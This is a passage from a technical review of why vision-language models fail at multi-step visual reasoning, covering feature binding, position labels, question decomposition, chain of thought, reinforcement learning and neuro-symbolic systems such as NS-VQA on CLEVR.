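*Choose* and *filter* questions depended little on the object in either case. The researchers attribute this to language priors. To check, they replaced the images with plain grey or random noise. The model kept 66% of its original accuracy on *filter* and 51% on *choose*, compared with 43% on *verify* and 32% on *relate*.

That check supports the explanation better for *filter* than for *choose*. On *choose*, the model kept 51% of its 89.4% accuracy without a usable image, which is a score of about 46%. Guessing would do about as well, because a *choose* question offers two answers, such as whether a chain is black or yellow. The model must therefore have used the images to reach 89%, even though averaging out the object's tokens lowered its accuracy only slightly. On *filter*, it still scored about 60% without a usable image, so a language prior could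 explain more of its accuracy.

### One spatial step, and a second model

GQA's *relate* questions involve several operations, so Gupta and colleagues repeated the tests on VSR (Visual Spatial Reasoning). Each of its 2,195 test items makes one claim about two objects, for example that a cat is behind a laptop, and the model labels it true or false. Feedforward knockout at the object's own tokens separated right from wrong answers in four of seven categories of relation, with d between −0.60 and −0.81. Knockout at the answer position did so in none.

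The researchers infer that single-step spatial errors arise while the network encodes the objects, and that multi-step questions add a later difficulty in retrieving what it has encoded. But the two datasets differ in answer format as well as in the number of steps, since VSR needs only a yes or no, while GQA's *relate* questions often need a word such as "bed". Varying the number of relations within one dataset would be a cleaner test.

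The results carried over only partly to LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has a different vision encoder. Feedforward knockout at the answer position again separated right from wrong answers on *query* (d = +0.48) and *exist* (−0.60), but the patterns for *select* and *relate* disappeared. Gupta and colleagues suggest that LLaVA's visual tokens are less specific to individual objects, so averaging out one object's tokens removes less. By their measure, objects were 4.2 times as separable in Qwen's tokens as in LLaVA's. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the two failure types most relevant to multi-step questions comes from one small model.

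### What the comparisons can support

The *relate* effects are statistically significant but small. If the values follow bell curves, a d of −0.17 means that a randomly chosen wrong answer shows a larger loss than a randomly chosen right one about 55% of the time. For the attention result, the figure is 59%. The *select* result is much clearer, and there the right answer shows the larger loss about 70% of the time.

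Some of the difference may also come from using log-probabilities. If an intervention halves the odds of the correct answer, a probability of 95% falls to 90%, which lowers the log-probability by 0.05, while a probability of 30% falls to 18%, which lowers it by 0.53. The same disturbance looks about ten times as large on a question the model was already getting wrong. This could produce the pattern for *relate* without any special reliance on the object. The averaging result for *select* goes the other way, which makes it more convincing.

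Gupta and colleagues go further and write that on *relate* questions, access to the correct visual information "actively harms performance". Their measurements do not show this. If attending to the object were harmful, blocking that attention should have made the correct answer more probable. Instead, blocking it made the correct answer less probable, with an average peak loss of 0.30 on the questions the model got wrong. Late attention to the object could equally mean that the model has not settled on an answer.

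The tests also leave out part of the chain. For a question about the furniture to the right of a white refrigerator, they disturbed only the tokens for the furniture, which would not reveal whether the model had picked the wrong refrigerator or none at all.

The order of the accuracies also does not show which operation is hardest. Both examples of *select* questions in the paper are yes-or-no questions, and one asks whether a helmet and a seat differ in colour. If the rest are similar, a score of 60.4% could mean that the model worked out about 21% of the answers and guessed the rest. Guessing helps much less on *relate*, where the scoring could also be harsh. When asked where a girl was, the model answered "water", but the answer key had "beach". The helmet question also requires finding two objects and comparing them, so a low *select* score does not mean that the model fails at finding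 a single object.

The model got only about 50 *filter* questions and 53 *choose* questions wrong, so differences between right and wrong answers are hard to detect. Although the interventions are causal, the link to correctness is a correlation, because Gupta and colleagues sorted the questions by whether the model had been right and did not show that changing any of these parts turns wrong answers into right ones.

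### Keeping attributes with their objects

Other research starts from binding, the problem of tracking which attributes belong to which object. Binding is difficult because networks reuse the same features for different objects. If "red" is represented the same way wherever it occurs, the network also has to record which object is red.

*Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) argued that many VLM errors come from difficulty tracking which features belong to which object. People make similar errors when they have to judge an image at a glance, and normally avoid them by attending to objects one at a time. The paper tested GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 on two visual search tasks with 4 to 50 distractors. All four models detected a green circle among red circles perfectly, however many there were. When the target was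 a green L among red Ls and green Ts, they were about 90% accurate with five objects and got much worse as more were added. Both tasks used crowded images, but only the second required matching a colour to a shape.

In another test, the models listed every object in a scene. Campbell and colleagues counted the "feature triplets" in each scene, which are sets of three objects where one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. For example, a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that mixes up their features could report a yellow X that is not there. The models made more errors in scenes with more triplets.

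This account explains why errors should increase with the number of objects. Five objects form 10 sets of three, while ten objects form 120. More steps would also add errors, because a phrase such as "the brown metal thing" requires the model to find two features on one object. In the earlier scene of eight objects, a model could combine the brown of the rubber cube E with the metal of its neighbour D, and continue to the next step from an object that does not exist.

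The binding account explains counting less well. The models counted worst when all the objects had the same colour and shape, which left no colours or shapes to mix up. Binding can cover this case only if it includes tracking which location holds which object. Campbell and colleagues also found that showing pairs of objects in separate images helped. GPT-4v, for instance, listed all the features correctly in 100% of problems, up from 85%. Separate images reduce interference between objects, but they may also give the model more visual tokens for each pair, so better perception could explain part of the improvement.

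Campbell and colleagues studied commercial models without examining their internals. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) looked for the same interference inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They showed the model single objects and compared its internal representations. Objects that shared a colour or a shape had partly similar representations, as expected if the model reuses features. When the model searched for a target among other objects, it attended mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target.

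### Neurons that respond to several features

Interference could also begin in the vision encoder. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni, 2025) examined 24,576 neurons in CLIP's encoder using 500 images of simple coloured shapes. It counted the shapes, colours and positions in the 30 images that most activated each neuron. Some of the most selective neurons responded to several features. One responded to squares, circles and pink.

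A neuron that responds to both squares and circles cannot distinguish them by itself, so the network has to combine its activity with that of other neurons. The more objects a scene contains, the more features activate the same neurons, and the more arrangements could have produced the same activity. If the model mistakes one arrangement for another at any step of a multi-step question, it could select the wrong object.

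The evidence that neurons with several roles cause binding errors is thin. Pairs of features that shared more neurons tended to lie closer together in CLIP's output, and a simple classifier confused them more often, but Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues call the correlation weak. Their classifier tested whether two features were easy to tell apart, not whether the network had assigned them to the right objects. A network with such neurons can still bind features accurately as long as its overall pattern of activity differs from scene to scene.

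*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) measures binding more directly and finds that the summary token, which some vision encoders use to represent a whole image, holds less than half of the information about which features belong together. This limitation matters most for dual encoders such as CLIP, which match an image to a caption using only that token, and less for VLMs, which use many visual tokens.

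### Labels that link words to places

Networks can also bind features correctly. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* that text-only models attach matching "binding IDs" to words that belong together. Given text about a green square and a blue circle, a model adds one pattern of numbers to "green" and "square" and another to "blue" and "circle".

Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi (2025), in *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding*, found similar labels connecting images to text. In one example, an image showed a green sphere and a red cube, and the text said that the green object contained item P. They replaced the internal representation of the sphere with that of a cone from another image. When asked what the cone contained, the model favoured item P, although the cone was not green. The model had evidently linked the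 item to a label shared by the sphere and the cone rather than to the colour.

In VLMs, these labels are largely spatial. In *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2026) gave seven models images of several objects, with captions that left out one object for the model to name. They identified three stages, each carried out by its own group of attention heads (the separate units that make up a layer's attention). The layer numbers are for Qwen2-VL, which has 28 layers.

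| Stage | What the heads do | Main layers |
|---|---|---|
| ID retrieval | find the position of each object the caption mentions | 12–16 |
| ID selection | work out the position of the missing object | 18–19 |
| Feature retrieval | use that position to look up colour and shape | 20–27 |

To test whether the models use these position labels, the researchers swapped the labels for two animals in realistic computer-generated images. The models named the wrong animal's colour in more than 79% of cases, whichever stage the researchers altered.

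The labels became less distinct when objects shared features. In an earlier version of the study, *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) tried to repair the labels in Qwen2-VL-7B by replacing the weak label for the missing object's position with an average from scenes where the objects had more distinct features. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Objects in the image | Distinct features | Shared features | Shared features, repaired label |
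|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 99 | 89 | 94 |
| 16 | 79 | 59 | 70 |

The repair recovered about half of the loss from shared features, which is stronger evidence than a correlation because the repair turned wrong answers into right ones. However, the repaired label also gave the model the position to describe, so the repair did part of the task for it. Performance also fell by 20 points when the number of objects rose from 9 to 16, even when the objects had distinct features, so sharing is not the only reason crowded scenes are hard.

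The 2026 study also included a one-relation question about the colour of the object directly above, below, left or right of another. Supplying the correct position label improved the answers of all five models that had room to improve, including Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the main model in Gupta and colleagues' study. So these models could often read the colour once they had the right position, and their difficulty was in working out that position from the relation.

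### Information outside the object

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* that much of the information about position lies outside the objects. They showed five models images with three objects in a row or column and asked about the object on a given side of another. Swapping the left and right objects' tokens usually left the answer unchanged. When they also swapped the strips of background around the objects, the answer switched. The vision encoder had spread information about the objects' order across the image, and the language model relied mainly on that information.

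On photographs, strengthening this signal raised accuracy on questions about left, right, above and below from 60% to 82% for Qwen2-VL-2B and from 53% to 72% for Gemma-3-4B. Random changes of the same kind added only 4 or 5 points. In the cases that strengthening corrected, the encoder had captured the arrangement, but the signal was too weak to determine the answer.

Visual information can also reach the answer through the words of the question. In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran models on photographs and their mirror images and swapped some of the internal activations between the two runs. In the early layers, swapping the activations of the visual tokens changed the model's answer about left and right. In a narrow band of middle layers, swapping only those of the words that named the objects was enough to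 change it, because the models had by then copied each object's location into the activations for its name.

Both results make Gupta and colleagues' interventions harder to interpret. After an object's tokens are averaged out, the background still contains information about the object's position. When the answer's direct attention to the object is blocked, information about the object can still reach the answer through the question's words. A small effect from either intervention therefore does not show that the model made no use of the object.

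Position labels may also help explain why chains of relations might be especially hard to answer directly. In the twelve-operation CLEVR question, for example, a model needs the sphere's position to select the brown metal thing, and then that object's position to select the cylinder. Qwen2-VL selects objects mainly in two layers and looks up their features right afterward, which may leave few layers for a second selection before it starts to answer. None of these studies tested two relations in a row, so this remains a prediction. Training might ease any such limit, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B learned to combine two CLEVR counts without writing any steps.

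## Does making a model work in steps close the gap?

If models fail multi-step questions because direct answering leaves no room for intermediate steps, then supplying those steps, or having the model write its own, should fix most of the errors. Writing down the necessary facts first did fix most composition failures on charts, but the researchers had chosen those facts in advance. Usually the model has to decide what to work out first, and a bad choice can make it miss a question it would otherwise have answered correctly.

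Suppose a model answers a share *a* of questions correctly on its own. If working in steps corrects a share *c* of its errors and spoils a share *h* of its right answers, its new accuracy is:

a + (1 − a) × c − a × h

If working in steps corrected 20% of a model's errors but turned 10% of its right answers into wrong ones, a model that started at 50% accuracy would gain 5 points, while one that started at 90% would lose 7. Working in steps can therefore raise accuracy on hard questions and lower it on easy ones.

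### Sub-questions from people and from models

Khan, Kumar BG and colleagues (2023) first tested human-written steps in *Exploring Question Decomposition for Zero-Shot VQA*. They put a sub-question from VQA-Introspect before each main question and tested BLIP-2, an early VLM with 3 billion parameters.

| Text in front of the main question | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.0 |
| Sub-question with a human answer | 88.6 |
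| The same words, scrambled | 84.9 |
| Sub-question with the model's own answer | 84.0 |
| Sub-question with no answer | 83.3 |

The human answers guided the model but also gave it information about what was in the picture. BLIP-2's language model gained even more from them without seeing the image, going from 57.4% to 72.0%. In a fairer test, BLIP-2 answered the sub-questions itself. This removed about a quarter of its errors, but a sub-question with no answer helped nearly as much. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from a hint about which detail mattered, not from the result of an intermediate step. Khan and colleagues point out that scrambling the words reduced the gain, so the model was not just reacting to keywords. Still, more than half of the gain remained after the scrambling.

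Sub-questions that models wrote were less useful. On A-OKVQA, a set of questions about photographs that often require outside knowledge, the larger BLIP-2 model's own sub-questions corrected 14% of its errors but turned 26% of its right answers into wrong ones. Its accuracy without sub-questions was about 53%, so decomposing every question would have lowered it by about 7 points.

The researchers' remedy was to decompose a question only when the model had little confidence in its first answer. This raised the larger model's accuracy on A-OKVQA by 1.9 points at best, using the confidence threshold that gave the largest gain. The biggest improvement on photographs is the least convincing. The researchers turned Winoground's captions into yes-or-no questions, and sub-questions from a tiny language model raised BLIP-2's accuracy by 22 points, from below chance. Many of those sub-questions were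 gibberish, which can't supply a missing step but may have shifted a bias towards "yes" or "no".

### The same trouble in later models

Models have improved greatly since BLIP-2, but breaking every question into smaller ones can still lower their accuracy. *Confidence-guided Refinement Reasoning for Zero-shot Question Answering* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images.

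| Method | MMMU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 50.2 |
| One sub-question | 47.6 |
| Five sub-questions | 47.6 |
| One chain of thought | 49.8 |
| Selected sub-questions | 51.9 |
| Vote among 5 chains of thought | 51.9 |
| Vote among 40 chains of thought | 56.6 |

In the "selected" version, the model writes five sub-questions, tries several pairs of them, and keeps the answer with the highest confidence. It skips these steps if its confidence in the direct answer is high enough. A new answer replaces the direct one only if its confidence is higher by a clear margin, because Jang and colleagues found that sub-questions raise a model's confidence whether or not they help. On average, sub-questions lowered accuracy by 0.3 points but raised confidence by 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

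The selected sub-questions probably did not help Qwen use the pictures. The method added 2.1 points on MMMU without the images and 1.7 points with them. MMMU also requires a lot of subject knowledge, which makes it a poor test of visual steps.

*Know-Show* (Sugandhika, Li and colleagues, 2025) requires much less knowledge. It has 2,500 questions about videos, such as where the refrigerator is as a person begins to open it. For most questions, the model must both draw a box around the right person or object and give a time during the action. For the others, it must identify which of several actions comes first, and when. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B three kinds of prompt. Scores are percentages, and a time in the last task had to be within two seconds of the correct time.

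| | Find the person | Find the object | Find both | Order and time of actions | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5.5 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| Chain of thought | 6.3 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| Sub-questions | 7.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 11.2 | 20.8 |
| People | 82.0 | 94.7 | 74.7 | 94.4 | |

Sub-questions more than doubled the time per question and did not consistently improve results. On the last task, they helped the model identify the right action (61.2%, up from 50.5%) but made it less accurate about when the action happened (16.2%, down from 26.9%). Scores this low are hard to interpret as evidence about steps, because a model that cannot draw a box around a refrigerator will fail however well it divides up the question.

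### A combined question that thinking does repair

A better test needs single steps that models already do well. *From Perception to Integration* (Xu, Tiwari and Zhang, 2026) builds such a test from simple shapes. Four recent models first made single judgments without written reasoning: the colour of a marked object, which side has more dots, where one object lies relative to another, and what shape is partly hidden. Their averages ranged from 87% to 91%. The combined task was to say which side of a picture had more red circles, when each side held 8 to 12 partly hidden red or blue shapes.

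The pictures came in matched pairs. Within a pair, the researchers changed only which shapes had which colours, so that the correct side switched. Guessing would get 50% of single pictures right and 25% of pairs. Each model saw 200 pictures, with these results in percent:

| Model | Pictures, direct | Pictures, thinking | Pairs, direct | Pairs, thinking | No answer within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
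| Qwen3.5-4B | 58.5 | 80.0 | 26 | 67 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5 | 94.0 | 36 | 89 | 5.5 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 52.0 | 73.5 | 7 | 57 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 57.5 | 54.5 | 15 | 34 | 42.0 |

Without thinking, the smaller Gemma model got exactly one picture right in about 90% of the pairs. Since there were only two possible answers, in those pairs it gave the same answer to both pictures, so its answer did not depend on the link between colour and shape.

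Thinking helped three of the models a great deal. The fourth, Gemma-4-12B, seems to have got worse, but it reached its output limit before answering on 84 of its 200 pictures. It was right on 109 of the 116 runs it finished, or 94%. Qwen3.5-9B was right on 188 of 189 finished runs, and Qwen3.5-4B on 160 of 162. These figures probably overstate the models' accuracy somewhat, because the unfinished pictures may have been harder.

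This is strong evidence that, for these pictures, the models had the visual information and needed more computation to combine it. But direct answering may also fail for other reasons. The single judgments involved fewer objects, often with the relevant one outlined, while the combined question required the model to recognize about 20 half-hidden shapes at once.

### Rewarding right answers

Prompting does not change a model's weights, so it cannot teach the model to ask better questions, but training might. Reinforcement learning from answer correctness requires questions with known answers, but it does not require worked solutions. The model writes several responses to each question, a program checks the final answers, and training makes responses with correct answers more likely.

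Amjith used a version called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each response with the others to the same question. If R is a response's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group, the response's advantage is:

A = (R − μ) / σ

Suppose two of eight responses are right and earn 1, while the six wrong ones earn −1. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so the right responses have an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

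Amjith trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with reinforcement learning in two ways. In the plain version, the model answered directly and earned a reward for a short, correct answer. In the self-questioning version, it also had to write and answer at least one sub-question before its final answer, without ever seeing an example of a good decomposition. On 500 A-OKVQA questions, the model scored 46.8% before this training, 51.6% after the plain version, and 52.2% after the self-questioning version. Self-questioning gave only three more correct answers than the plain version, a difference well within chance variation.

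Amjith tested the model trained on A-OKVQA on CLEVR. It scored 81.0% when forced to use sub-questions, while the untrained model scored 97.4% answering directly. The training had not damaged the model's vision, because it scored 97.6% when prompted to answer directly. A model trained to ask itself sub-questions on CLEVR lost much less accuracy when using them, scoring 97.2% with sub-questions and 98.6% without.

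The results on the two datasets look less contradictory when corrected and spoiled answers are counted separately. On A-OKVQA, self-questioning corrected 69 of the untrained model's 266 errors and spoiled 42 of its 234 right answers, or 18%. The rate of spoiled answers was similar on CLEVR, where it must have been between 17% and 20%, but there were only 13 errors to correct. Some of the spoiled answers were due to scoring, because the model often found the right idea in a sub-answer and then reworded it so that it no longer matched the answer key.

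Amjith is more hopeful, concluding that the skill of decomposing questions carried over from CLEVR's images of simple solids to the photographs in A-OKVQA. A model that learned self-questioning on CLEVR scored 49.4% on A-OKVQA, while one with plain training on CLEVR scored 47.0%. But the difference is only 12 questions, and the study reports no score for the self-questioning prompt on a model without CLEVR training, so the prompt alone might have produced the gain.

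Sub-questions had little opportunity to help on either dataset, because the model could already answer nearly all CLEVR questions, and many A-OKVQA questions depend more on knowledge than on a chain of visual steps.

### Two skills learned apart

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Compositional Ability Gap in Vision-Language Reasoning Model*, chose tasks that leave far more room for improvement. In one, the model calculates the areas of shapes in a picture from their labelled dimensions. In the other, it finds the shape nearest to a given target on a grid. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL models on 4,000 examples of each task, then tested them on a combination they had not been trained on, which was to find the total area of the target and its nearest neighbour. They repeated the experiment with written descriptions instead of pictures.

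The researchers compared reinforcement learning with supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions. These are the percentages of combined questions that the models answered correctly:

| Training on the separate skills | 3B, text | 7B, text | 3B, pictures | 7B, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4 | 46.4 | 5.8 | 13.0 |
| Supervised | 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 7.2 |
| Reinforcement | 93.0 | 81.2 | 17.4 | 31.2 |

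Supervised training made the models worse at combining the skills, even though its examples spelled out every step. The models had apparently learned two fixed routines and could not deviate from either. Reinforcement learning worked very well in text but left most picture questions unsolved. All the trained models wrote out their reasoning, so a lack of written steps can't explain the difference between text and pictures.

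Li and colleagues then changed the reinforcement training in two ways. The model had to describe the picture before it began to reason, and it earned partial rewards for correct intermediate results, such as the area of one shape or the distance between two. The effect on the 7B model, again in percent, depended on having both:

| Reinforcement training | Areas | Nearest shape | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
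| Plain | 74.6 | 83.2 | 31.2 |
| With a description first | 87.4 | 84.6 | 28.0 |
| With rewards for intermediate results | 76.0 | 85.8 | 39.6 |
| With both | 73.8 | 88.4 | 52.8 |

Describing the picture first improved the separate skills but slightly lowered the combined score. It raised the combined score only when training also checked the intermediate results. That may be why Amjith's sub-questions added so little, since the reward checked whether a sub-question was present, not whether it was useful. Checking intermediate results also takes more work, because someone has to know the correct ones for every training question.

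Even the best version left a gap. If the model had used the two skills as reliably in the combined question as in the separate tests, it would have scored at least 62%, however the errors were distributed, but it scored 52.8%. This comparison is rough because the combined pictures could be larger than those in the area task. However, the shortfall under plain reinforcement learning, where the model scored 31.2% against a minimum of 58%, is too large to dismiss for that reason.

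### When thinking helps and when it harms

Results from other benchmarks are just as mixed, and the type of task explains much of the variation. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), turning on thinking in 12 open models raised their accuracy by 13.9 points on counting colours but lowered it by 8.9 points on volumes. Average accuracy over all tasks barely changed. *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026) found that a chain of thought raised GPT-4o's score by 1.1 points. It helped mainly on questions about inferring or applying rules, and it helped little or lowered the score on counting patterns and spotting differences.

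*The Gordian Knot for VLMs* (2026) makes the cleanest comparison because it presents the same questions about knots both as diagrams and as symbolic codes. Thinking raised GPT-5's overall score from 43.0% to 52.3%, but almost all of that gain came on the symbolic versions. Thinking did help every model at every level on the photograph grids of Malagurski Törtei and colleagues, most of all when the model had to find a rule for a single attribute. Thinking seems to help models reason about facts they already have much more than it helps them get those facts from the picture.

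Extra steps can also lower accuracy, and the simplest cause is that errors carry forward. A model that miscounts in its first sentence will usually keep the wrong number to the end. Each added step is another chance for such a mistake, so accuracy falls most on questions that needed no steps. Amjith's model, for example, lost the most accuracy on colour questions.

Many sub-questions also just rephrase the original question. For a question about which sport people were playing, Amjith's model generated sub-questions about what activity the people were doing and what game it was. On CLEVR, it often repeated the original question almost word for word. Such rephrasing adds no information and gives the model a second chance to answer the same question wrongly.

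A third cause is that attention to the image fades as the text grows. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) reports that thinking models rely increasingly on their own earlier text as the chain gets longer, even when they appear to be checking the picture again. *When to Think and When to Look*, which compared ten versions of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, found that long chains often ignore the image and end in a wrong answer. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) reports that showing the image again partly relieves the problem.

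A model can reasonably rely on text it has already written. Once it has written down the right counts, for example, it can compare them without the image. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) cut off models' direct access to the image partway through an answer but kept everything the models had already computed. Accuracy still depended on that access under some ways of generating the answer but not others. Relying on text becomes a problem when the model's first reading of the image was wrong, because the model cannot notice the error if it no longer consults the image.

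Length alone is a poor guide to quality. *ThinkWise* (2026) found that two rival methods produced responses three to eight times as long as its own and were less accurate on average. Long reasoning also does some of its harm because the model never finishes. Xu and colleagues trained a small detector to read a model's internal state every 256 tokens and stop the reasoning once an answer seemed ready. On the general benchmark MMStar, this cut Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning by 87% and raised its accuracy from 66.9% to 69.9%. Stopping early gained 121 right answers on questions where full reasoning had hit the limit of 6,144 tokens, but lost 76 on questions where full reasoning had finished, so that model usually benefited from reasoning it could complete.

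Before a model starts reasoning, it may already carry some information about whether reasoning will help. In *Does Reasoning Improve Seeing?*, Bi, Song and colleagues (2026) labelled questions by whether reasoning had improved accuracy, and found that a simple classifier could often predict the label from the final layer of InternVL and Qwen3-VL models. The signal was clearer in models trained to reason. The researchers could also shift a model between careful looking and abstract reasoning by strengthening or weakening particular attention heads, and this improved accuracy by up to 5.3%. Choosing when to reason therefore looks more promising than reasoning every time, as it did for BLIP-2 in 2023.

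### Cropping, zooming and pointing

Written steps can't restore visual detail that the model never received. When a model reasons only in text, the encoder processes the image once, at the start. Some newer models can also crop, enlarge or rotate the image as they reason, which gives them new visual tokens for the relevant part. These operations test a different explanation for errors than written steps do. If cropping fixes an error, the model lacked visual detail or was attending to the wrong part of the image.

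In Budny and colleagues' tests, such tools helped o3 match rotated figures but not count overlapping shapes of one colour. *S1-VL* (2026) describes a scientific model that manipulates the image only when this is likely to help, and otherwise reasons in text. *See2Think* (2026) examined whether models use the intermediate images they work with. Correct images sometimes added little, but corrupted ones could lower accuracy, which suggests that models do use them. No single strategy was best overall.

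An alternative that takes less compute is to have the model mark objects in the image as it reasons. In *Thinking with Visual Grounding*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma3-4B to add a point or a box to its reasoning whenever it referred to an object. On two counting and four spatial benchmarks, this version did better than one trained to reason in words alone. On the spatial benchmarks, it matched and sometimes beat a Gemma model nearly seven times its size. Both versions wrote steps, so the advantage must come from tying the steps to places in the image. However, the training also taught the model where objects are, using outlines from a separate segmentation program, so part of the gain may come from better localization in general.

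Sugandhika and colleagues tried something similar for video without any training. Each time Qwen2.5-VL-7B began a new reasoning step, their method, GRAM, inserted another copy of the 64 video tokens the model was attending to most. It also added written timestamps between the frames. Accuracy at finding the person rose from 6.3% to 26.6%, and accuracy at finding the object rose from 2.4% to 21.2%. Repeating the video tokens without the timestamps gave 9.7% and 2.2%, and the timestamps alone gave 18.2% and 9.2%. Repeating the tokens thus helped much more when the model also had timestamps to identify each moment. On the hardest questions, which required locating both hands and the object they were handling, GRAM still scored zero.

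## Do systems that separate seeing from reasoning avoid the gap?

A VLM that works in steps still uses one network to read the image and reason about it. An older approach divides the work among three parts. One turns the image into a list of objects, another turns the question into a program, and the third, an executor, runs the program on the list. If the gap arises because a single network fails to combine seeing and reasoning, these systems should not have it.

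### One question through the three parts

The clearest example is NS-VQA, which Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018) built for CLEVR in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*. Its scene parser outlines each object, labels its size, colour, material and shape, and estimates its position. Its question parser, a recurrent network, translates the question into CLEVR's operations. Its executor is untrained Python code with one hand-written function for each operation.

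Suppose an image shows, from left to right, a green cube, a blue sphere, a red cube and a grey cylinder. The question is "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?"

| Step | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | scene | all four objects |
| 2 | filter sphere | a set containing the blue sphere |
| 3 | unique | the blue sphere |
| 4 | relate right | the red cube and the grey cylinder |
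| 5 | filter cube | a set containing the red cube |
| 6 | unique | the red cube |
| 7 | query colour | red |

At step 4, the executor compares the positions in the list and does not use the picture. If the list and the program are both right, the answer is too, so this system cannot have a composition failure. Every error must come from one of the two parsers, and a person can read their output to see which. For example, if the scene parser labels the red cube brown, the system answers "brown" and the mistake is visible in the list.

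### From modules to a fixed executor

NS-VQA grew out of neural module networks, which handle the steps of a question separately but don't separate seeing from reasoning. A module is a small trained network for one kind of step. A *find* module marks regions of the image, a *relocate* module moves from one marked region to a related one, and a *count* module turns the marks into a number. The system connects the modules differently for each question.

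Early versions relied on a general-purpose grammar parser to choose the arrangement of modules. Johnson and colleagues found that the parser produced nothing usable for 28.9% of a sample of CLEVR questions, and the system fell back on a default network. In *Learning to Reason* (2017), Hu, Andreas and colleagues instead trained a network to choose the arrangement. Their system scored 83.7% on CLEVR when it first learned from CLEVR's programs, but 69.0% when it had to discover good arrangements from the answers alone. Without the programs, it scored between 49% and 54% on attribute comparisons, about chance, because it also had to learn how to connect the modules.

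Two other systems, FiLM and MAC, did very well without programs. FiLM (Perez, Strub and colleagues, 2017) uses the question to adjust an image network. For each feature F in the network, it computes a multiplier γ and an offset β from the question, then replaces F with γF + β. A multiplier near zero switches a feature off, so the same network can process an image differently for each question. MAC, from *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning* (2018), chains together identical cells that each perform one reasoning step and update a memory. Both systems learn all their steps from questions and answers.

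The table shows CLEVR accuracy in percent, as reported by Perez and colleagues and Yi and colleagues. Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues built the second module network for their 2017 follow-up to CLEVR.

| System | Programs used in training | Count | Compare attributes | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 86.7 | 96.0 | 92.6 |
| Module network (Hu and colleagues) | 700,000 | 68.5 | 88.7 | 83.7 |
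| Module network (2017 follow-up) | 700,000 | 92.7 | 98.9 | 96.9 |
| FiLM | none | 94.3 | 99.1 | 97.7 |
| MAC | none | 97.1 | 99.5 | 98.9 |
| NS-VQA | 270 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.8 |

### What near-perfect scores proved

The NS-VQA result shows that CLEVR is solvable when a system perceives the scene correctly and runs the right program. This is largely to be expected, because CLEVR's answers come from running programs on scene graphs. *Understanding in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) notes that module networks can reach perfect accuracy on CLEVR if they receive a perfect scene graph.

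FiLM and MAC came within about two points of NS-VQA without separating seeing from reasoning, so the scores do not show that separation is necessary. Separation did reduce the number of programs needed for training and make the intermediate steps more trustworthy. When Yi and colleagues checked the programs directly, the 2017 module network had recovered only about half of them correctly after training on 9,000 examples, while NS-VQA had recovered 88% after training on 500. The module network often wrote a long, wrong program that happened to produce the right answer.

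All these systems were also trained on CLEVR's images and questions, and NS-VQA had CLEVR's rules written into its executor. On the human-written questions in CLEVR-Humans, NS-VQA scored at most 67.8%, 32 points lower than on CLEVR. The images were no harder, so most of the drop must come from the questions.

### New colours on familiar shapes

CoGenT swaps the colours of cubes and cylinders between training and testing, which exposed a weakness in the other parser. Yi and colleagues trained NS-VQA on one set of colours and compared it with earlier systems. FiLM's score for new pairings reflects the use of a method that Perez and colleagues added to help with unseen combinations.

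| System | Familiar pairings (%) | New pairings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention system | 80.3 | 68.7 |
| Module network (2017 follow-up) | 96.6 | 73.7 |
| FiLM | 98.3 | 78.8 |
| NS-VQA | 99.8 | 63.9 |
| NS-VQA, shape read from a grey image | 99.6 | 98.4 |

The system that most fully separated seeing from reasoning did worst on the new pairings of shape and colour. Yi and colleagues traced the problem to the scene parser, which had learned to judge an object's shape partly by its colour. They then trained it further on 1,000 images with the new pairings. Its score on those rose to 98.9%, but its score on the original pairings fell to 64.9%, apparently because it had replaced one false association with the opposite one.

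The parser's design may have contributed. For ordinary CLEVR, its object detector sorted objects into 48 categories, one for each combination of color, material and shape, such as "blue rubber cube". If Yi and colleagues kept these categories for CoGenT, 16 of them had no training examples.

Giving the scene parser a separate shape network that received only grey images nearly eliminated the problem, without any change to the question parser or the executor. The best argument for separation is that the researchers could find the faulty part and replace it. But they also had to know that colour was the misleading cue, which is much harder to work out for photographs.

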